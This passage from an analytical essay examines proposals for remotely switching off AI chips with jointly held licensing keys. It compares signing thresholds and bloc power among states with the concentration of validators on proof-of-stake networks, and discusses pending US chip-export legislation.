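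Each licence is made for one block's random number, so an authoriser could renew one owner's licences and refuse another's. Buterin's scheme is designed to prevent this. Petrie does not settle who the authoriser should be, but mentions domestic regulators and countries that have signed an international agreement. He suggests a quorum of independent parties to protect against key theft, and lists multi-party approval as a future extension, but gives no number of signers. He recommends keeping backups in several places in case keys are lost, although each backup is another copy to guard.

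Aarne and Petrie describe a different signing rule for these licences. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough to keep a chip running, so chips would stop only if all of those states refused.

| Proposal | Signatures that keep chips running | Refusals that stop them | Can the signers single out one owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aarne and Petrie, shared rules | A majority, at each expiry | Half or more | Not by design, but perhaps through a private extension |
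| Aarne and Petrie, licences | Any one of several states | All of them | Only if all agree |
| Buterin | Three of three, every week | One | No |
| Petrie | One authoriser, or a quorum of unstated size | Depends on the quorum | Yes |

Any of these schemes would take years to cover most of the world's computing power, because existing chips have no such switch. Petrie cites an estimate that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If that continued, every new chip had a switch from a certain date, and nobody scrapped the older chips early, the older chips would still provide 10 percent of the total after 33 months and 1 percent after five and a half years. A shutdown could first achieve the lower and upper ends of Buterin's target at those two points, respectively.

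### Objections and replies

Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, opposes remote off-switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that chips should have no kill switches or backdoors because these would help hackers and hostile states.

Petrie's main design partly answers Reber's objection because the chip holds only public keys. A thief would have to take private keys from the authoriser, or from several parties if there is a quorum. Stolen keys would let the thief approve chips but not switch them off. To cause a shutdown, an attacker would have to destroy enough keys or cut off communication for long enough. Petrie recommends licences that last for days, which would leave time to restore contact. Reber's objection is therefore strongest against a scheme like Buterin's, where losing one key of three would stop everything within a week.

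States may also distrust the hardware. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards. They recommend open designs, with experts from rival states justifying every choice to one another. If that failed, each of two blocs could make its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock unless both processors gave the same output. That would protect each bloc from the other's backdoors, but it would also amount to a two-of-two scheme in hardware, in which a fault in either processor could stop the device.

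Governments could abuse the system against companies or their own citizens. Aarne and Petrie propose restricting enforcement to specialised AI chips, always allowing computing in small clusters, and making permission for some approved uses irrevocable. These safeguards depend on the baseline ruleset, which Aarne and Petrie say would be very hard to implement in early versions.

Petrie also notes two practical drawbacks. Faults in the security blocks could stop legitimate work, though engineers already manage the same risk in other parts of a chip. The chips would also have to send out roughly 10 kilobytes to request licences, which might worry operators of data centres deliberately cut off from outside networks.

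The rules themselves are also hard to write. A chip would have to judge from technical information alone whether a computation is dangerous, but the harm often depends on what people do with the results. Aarne and Petrie suggest a compromise in which chips block a few kinds of training outright and states share verifiable test results for other powerful models.

Their own analysis casts some doubt on enforced rules. They model two blocs that can either keep an agreement, which is worth 1 to each, or cheat and start a race. Winning the race is worth *W*, and both losing it and a catastrophe are worth 0. If *p* is the chance of a catastrophe and *q* is the chance that the first to cheat wins when there is none, the agreement is stable as long as

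*W* × (1 − *p*) × *q* < 1.

With *W* at 1.5 and *p* at 10 percent, cheating is worthwhile only if *q* is above 74 percent. With *W* at 2, that threshold falls to 56 percent. Both figures assume that losing is worth nothing, which makes agreements look more stable than they may be. If losing were worth half as much as the agreement, the 74 percent threshold would fall to 61 percent.

Enforced rules could raise *q*. If one bloc secretly escaped the restrictions, the other would need time to free its own chips. Under an agreement based on proofs, it could respond immediately. Aarne and Petrie therefore think proofs alone would probably be more stable, provided the proofs can address the risks. Enforced rules would be better if a cheater could do decisive damage within hours, which Aarne and Petrie did not find plausible in April 2025.

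### What exists in December 2026

None of the three chip bills that Congress was preparing to pass in early December 2026 would create jointly held keys. The closest is the Chip Security Act, which concerns where chips are. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require a security mechanism on covered chips sent abroad, so that officials could check whether anyone had illegally diverted them. The Commerce Department would choose whether to use software, hardware or periodic inspections. Rehman, who has no legal training, argues that inspections should be random or at very short notice, and that the deadlines are too long.

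*US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reported on 4 December that the bill would be added to the annual defence bill, along with two others. The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China for at least 18 months, and the MATCH Act would restrict exports of chip-making equipment. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add them. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that this was the first time he had signalled support for the measures. Congress had not yet passed the defence bill.

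The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's chip-tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had privately told him that tracking was feasible, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

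On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its tool for verifying the identity and location of chips. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Nvidia gave no start date, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, estimates that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country but not the building.

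Petrie and colleagues expected US export controls and companies' wish to protect their models from theft to bring in funding for much of the technology that flexHEGs need. If it develops that way, one manufacturer or one government would probably control the first off-switches. Sharing control later would be difficult. In Petrie's main design, the manufacturer wires the authoriser's public key into the circuit, so nobody could add another approver to a finished chip. The authoriser could divide its private key among several states, but they could not be sure that it had not kept a copy.

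## Which lessons carry over from validators to chip keys?

If an authoriser divided its key among several states but secretly kept a copy, it could still use the key alone. Multichain had the same weakness, because one man's cloud account held every share of its key. Other lessons from blockchains apply to AI chips only as far as the two settings are similar.

Few authors have compared validators with jointly held chip keys. Vitalik Buterin comes closest in *d/acc*, which proposes weekly signatures for AI hardware. He also argues that "adversarially-robust governance technology" makes Ethereum more secure and helps to defend society, but he discusses the tools rather than who ended up controlling them. In *Slaying the Dragon* (2025), Balietti, Saggese and colleagues study decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), in which token holders vote on rules that programs on a blockchain carry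 out. They discuss concentrated token ownership and low turnout alongside the rise of AI, but their concern is AI systems that make decisions with little human oversight. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, lists the allocation of power in a DAO that governs AI as an open research question. In arms control, researchers have proposed blockchain-based escrows for releasing treaty declarations in stages, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

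Nobody seems to have compared the history of validators with the plans for chip keys. Any lesson for chip keys is therefore inferred from evidence about validators, and it depends on the conditions in the table.

| Condition | Proof-of-stake networks | Jointly held chip keys |
|---|---|---|
| Can someone buy control? | Yes, on the open market | Seats are not for sale, though a signature might be |
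| Can holders delegate it? | Yes, to pools, exchanges and hired operators | Yes, by agreement or by habit |
| How many hold it? | Thousands, but five to seven operators can block Ethereum | Two or three in some plans, dozens in others |
| Who may join? | Anyone with the deposit | Whoever the existing members admit |
| Is misuse visible? | Contradictory votes are, private deals are not | Only if signatures are public and inspectors can find the chips |
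| Does misuse cost the holder? | Yes for contradictory votes, no for censorship | Only if other states retaliate |
| Can users leave with a copy? | Yes | Not of the chips, but they can copy trained models |

### Buying votes and borrowing them

On a proof-of-stake network, anyone with enough money can buy votes without asking the other voters. Bitmine owned no ether before the middle of 2025 and had about 12 percent of Ethereum's stake by October 2026. A treaty body does not sell seats, though a government could offer another aid, trade or military protection in return for its signature. The terms would differ for each pair of governments, and they would probably keep them secret, so chip keys have no equivalent to published costs of attack, such as the estimate of $50.7 billion for Ethereum.

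Some designs would reintroduce a market. In *Crypto-fed Computation*, a user destroys tokens on a blockchain and receives a corresponding number of single-use keys that unlock computing power. If people could trade those tokens, the largest buyer could run the most computation, and the history of proof-of-stake networks would be a much better guide.

Delegation carries over more easily because it needs no market. *On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, 2026) finds that registering tokens, staking them and delegating votes all concentrate power in DAOs, although designers introduced these features to improve security or participation. Similarly, a small signatory state might follow an ally's advice on technical questions it cannot assess itself. It would keep its key and its seat, but the ally would in practice control its vote.

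Dividing one government's vote among several people would not make it more independent. Aarne and Petrie consider giving a state's votes to separate representatives, but expect the state to make them vote as a bloc. Companies split their own keys in a similar way. According to Ethereum IPTF guidance on Ethereum's website, the signers in a shared-key arrangement between institutions typically represent internal roles, such as operations, compliance and treasury, as well as outside approvals. Internal signers protect a company against one dishonest employee, but they are a single controlling party if the same boss can instruct them all.

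### A small group with a closed door

A node operator interviewed for *Decentralization* (2025) said there was "typically nothing to stop collusion" among validators, but expected it to get harder as the number of participants grew. Size would do little to prevent collusion among three or nine signatories to a chip key, because they would already meet regularly to negotiate.

Newcomers did more than any rule to reduce Lido's share of Ethereum's stake. They could do so because anyone who meets the staking requirements can take part, as Brookings' *The hidden danger of re-centralization in blockchain platforms* explains. In a treaty body, existing members would have to admit a newcomer, and those who benefit from the current balance would have a reason to refuse.

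Concentration would probably also happen at a different pace. Lido gained almost two percentage points a month in its first 17 months, as depositors chose it one by one. A bloc of signatories could form within a week of an election or a new alliance, or it might not form for decades. The rates measured on Ethereum and Solana cannot help predict when one would form.

Because a treaty has a closed list of members, a limit of one key per state would be much easier to enforce than Cardano's limit on pool size. A powerful state could still control extra keys through dependent states. The Soviet Union in effect had three votes in the UN General Assembly, because Ukraine and Belarus had seats of their own.

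The original choice of members would matter more than it does on a blockchain. The same node operator thought that whoever creates and distributes a network's first tokens can collude, unless there is proof that ownership is spread out. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms for controlling AI hardware and lists how to choose signatories among the unsolved problems of multiparty control.

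Once manufacturers had built the public keys into chips, both the list of keys and the signature method would be hard to change. Ethereum IPTF warns that a sufficiently powerful quantum computer would break ECDSA, a common signature method. Petrie's off-switch circuits are designed for ECDSA, according to Ansari. A blockchain can switch methods through a software update, even if awkwardly, but a chip built this way could not.

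### Detecting misuse and paying for it

Holders of chip keys can act in secret more easily than Ethereum validators, whose signed votes are public. Buterin suggests requiring every signature to appear on a blockchain, which would reveal if the holders privately extended old rules.

It would not reveal chips that someone had tampered with or hidden. Aarne and Petrie propose that inspectors test a random sample of new devices, perhaps one in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the sample would have a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of including at least one. The chance would be about 10 percent with 100 compromised devices and 99 percent with 5,000. The inspectors would also have to recognise the flaw. A state could claim that a shipment had got lost while it was running the chips in a secret data centre.

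Governments are better at hiding things than validators are. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends Plan A, in which the US and China delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. A reader commenting on its announcement argued that both governments could probably run covert projects, and that if each had a very efficient method for building superintelligence, either could secretly break the agreement.

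The two settings differ even more in what misusers lose. A group needs at least a third of the stake to block finality on Ethereum, and the inactivity leak then drains that stake. Blocking power and potential losses therefore grow together, at least for holders who vote with their own coins. Chip keys don't link the two. Suppose all three signatories must renew the chips' permission to run, and one of them owns 1 percent of the world's AI chips. By refusing, it could stop all of the chips while losing the use of only its own 1 percent. Its businesses might also lose access to AI services hosted abroad, but its total loss would probably still be much smaller than that of a state with half of the chips.

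An outsider who wanted a shutdown would therefore do best to approach the signatory with the least to lose. Other governments could retaliate, but they would first have to agree that the refusal was misconduct, which would be hard if the signatory cited safety concerns.

### Leaving with a copy

After losing control of their network, many Steem users copied its ledger and continued on Hive. Chip owners could not copy their chips this way. Aarne and Petrie expect that a state able to make its own chips could leave an agreement gradually, by producing chips without the controls. Others would have time to react, because no single state currently has a complete supply chain for the most advanced chips. Ansari reports that, as of 2023, fewer than two dozen factories made chips below 14 nanometres, roughly the advanced end of the industry.

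An easy exit protects the losing side on a blockchain, because the winner can end up with a network that nobody uses. Under a chip agreement, however, a state that left could do what the agreement was meant to prevent. Aarne and Petrie raise the possibility of spreading the supply chain so that no state or bloc could make chips alone. That would strengthen the agreement, but it would also deny minority states the easy exit that is the main protection for minorities on blockchains.

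An outvoted state would still have some ways around the joint controls. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that someone with moderate expertise could use a model's published weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, without the computing power needed to train it. The state could therefore keep running models it already had by using uncontrolled chips, although it would struggle to train much larger ones. *5 Plan A scenarios* adds that it might be hard to stop people with physical access to a chip from disabling its controls.

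States that could neither make chips nor defeat the controls would need a different kind of protection. Ethereum IPTF recommends that when a custodian can refuse to co-sign a transaction, the customer should have a way out that doesn't depend on the custodian, such as a transaction signed in advance or one that takes effect after a delay. The nearest equivalent for chips is probably Aarne and Petrie's baseline ruleset for small-scale work.

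### Lessons that do not need a market

Some findings from the earlier cases depend only on arithmetic or on how organisations handle keys, so they should apply to states as well as to validators. The most basic lesson is to count the parties that control the keys instead of the keys themselves. For chip keys, this means asking who can give each signatory orders, who runs the equipment that holds its key, and who could replace the signatory's leaders.

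Temporary permissions should expire automatically, unlike the one that helped thieves empty the Ronin bridge. A treaty could require an end date on every permission to sign for another state. Someone may still seek an extension, as happened with the powers of Lido's emergency committee, but would have to ask openly.

Signatories also need to watch the intermediaries between them and the chips. In February 2025, thieves took $1.5 billion from the crypto exchange Bybit by compromising the interface its signers used, according to Spark's *Bitcoin Multisig for DAO Treasuries*. More signers would not have helped if they had all relied on the same interface. With AI chips, the intermediary might be the manufacturer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* describes an arrangement in which a regulator renews each chip's licence and the chip's producer administers it. The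 producer might then be able to delay or withhold licences however many states had signed them. Each signatory should therefore use its own equipment to check what it is signing, and licences should be able to reach the chips by more than one route.

Who can block a decision matters as well as who can approve one. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* observes that joint control makes it harder for anyone to act alone, but could also give enormous power to every party with a veto. Under Plan A, for example, data-centre chips would eventually carry software that lets either the US or China halt them at any time, according to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, which defends the plan. Keeping the chips running would take the consent of both governments, so the blocking share is one of two.

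The blog post mostly answers critics who fear government surveillance, and argues that the burden on industry would be similar to that of the rules for addictive medicines. A separate question is what either government could demand in return for not halting the chips. The answer depends largely on whether a government that ordered a halt would also have to stop its own chips.

Signatories can also block a decision by accident, if they lose contact. Ansari lists how to handle unresponsive signatories as another unsolved problem. Suppose six of nine signatures are needed and two members lose contact. If the threshold stays at six, any two of the remaining seven can block. If the rules instead require two thirds of the members still in contact, the threshold falls to five and blocking takes three. This second rule would work like Ethereum's inactivity leak and have the same weakness, because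 a group that could cut its rivals' communications could remove them from the count.

### Nine signatories, six signatures

Control can shift a lot even when every key stays where it is. Suppose nine states hold one key each, and AI chips need six signatures to keep running. If every state decides for itself, six must agree to keep the chips running, and any four can stop them by refusing to sign (9 − 6 + 1 = 4).

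Suppose that three of the states begin to defer to a fourth, which then controls four signatures. A public register would still list nine signatories, but the fourth state would need only two others to reach six, so the fewest parties able to permit would fall from six to three. It could also withhold four signatures, so the fewest parties able to block would fall from four to one.

| Keys in the bloc | Fewest parties to permit | Fewest parties to block | Bloc's share of keys | Bloc's influence |
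|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 4 | 11% | 11% |
| 2 | 5 | 3 | 22% | 25% |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 33% | 43% |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 44% | 67% |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 56% | 80% |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 100% |

The last column is the bloc's Shapley value, or how often the bloc provides the deciding signature. This value closely matched stake share on the ten networks that Motepalli and Jacobsen studied. It doesn't match key share in a committee of this size, where a bloc with 44 percent of the keys has a Shapley value of two thirds.

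Raising the threshold would not solve the problem. If the chips needed eight signatures, a bloc of four states would need four others to grant permission, but it could still block permission alone, as could any two of the other states. With a threshold of five, the bloc would need one other state's help either to grant permission or to block it.

Deference can be hard to detect from voting records. Suppose that four states decide independently and each approves 90 percent of requests. All four would agree on about 66 percent of requests, and the chance that they agree on ten in a row would be only 1.5 percent. But if each approves 99 percent of routine weekly renewals, that chance rises to 67 percent, so a long run of agreement is weak evidence of deference. Contested decisions are more informative, though even there the states may agree because they have the same interests.

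The treaty could instead choose its numbers on the assumption that some signatories will form a bloc. If there are *n* signatories, *k* signatures are needed and the largest plausible bloc has *b* keys, three conditions limit the bloc's power:

- It cannot permit alone if *k* > *b*.
- It cannot block alone if *n* − *k* + 1 > *b*.
- It cannot help two separate groups to approve contradictory decisions if 2*k* − *n* > *b*.

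The second condition means *k* is at most *n* − *b*. Combining this with the third gives *n* > 3*b*, so the bloc must hold less than a third of the keys. Ethereum's finality rule has the same limit.

| Largest bloc to withstand | Fewest signatories | Signatures needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 |
| 2 | 7 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 13 | 9 |

A six-of-nine threshold therefore withstands a bloc of two. A bloc of three could not permit or block anything alone, but it could sign two contradictory decisions, such as a strict new rule and a secret extension of the old one.

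If major states insist on a veto, no choice of numbers can meet the second condition. The treaty could then only limit what a veto can block, for example by confining it to research chips.

### Is the comparison too loose?

Even someone who accepts all of this arithmetic could doubt that lessons from validators apply to governments. Validators are mostly businesses seeking income from their stake, whereas states want security and influence, negotiate over many issues at once, and can threaten one another with more than the loss of a deposit. The evidence from small signing committees is also biased, because it comes largely from bridges that thieves robbed.

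Nuclear weapons may be a closer precedent than validators, but the comparison is also imperfect. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* compares multiparty control of AI training with permissive action links, which require several authorised people to unlock a nuclear weapon. It also compares computing power with uranium, because both are hard to produce and inspectors can keep track of them. However, chips are not radioactive, so border officials cannot detect them in the same way, and nothing in nuclear proliferation closely resembles the release of a model's weights. If even two dangerous technologies differ this much, we should be more cautious still about comparing governments with cryptocurrency businesses.

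This objection is a convincing reason not to borrow numbers from validator networks. We shouldn't use Lido's growth to estimate how quickly one state could dominate a treaty body, or the price of ether to estimate what a signature would cost. The objection is much weaker against the findings about counting and key management. If three signatories defer to a fourth, the fourth controls four signatures, whether the signatories are companies or governments.

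The nuclear precedent also leaves out much of the problem of sharing control over chip keys. The people who unlock a weapon usually serve one government, and the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear facilities but holds no key that keeps them running. By contrast, members of blockchain signing committees have had to act jointly across separate organisations while thieves were attacking them.

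A good auditor might give most of this advice without knowing anything about blockchains. The blockchain cases add evidence that capable organisations neglected it even with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake. That is a good reason to write the precautions into a treaty instead of trusting each signatory to take them.

Another objection is that the advice is premature. Ansari gives multiparty control the lowest of four feasibility ratings, "speculative", because no prototype exists. He also thinks many states would refuse to let anyone switch off their chips remotely, and finds that designs for sharing that power have not been worked out in detail. He cites an estimate that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four to spread widely enough. But signatories and thresholds can be chosen before the hardware is ready, and they would be much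 easier to change before manufacturers began putting the keys into chips.
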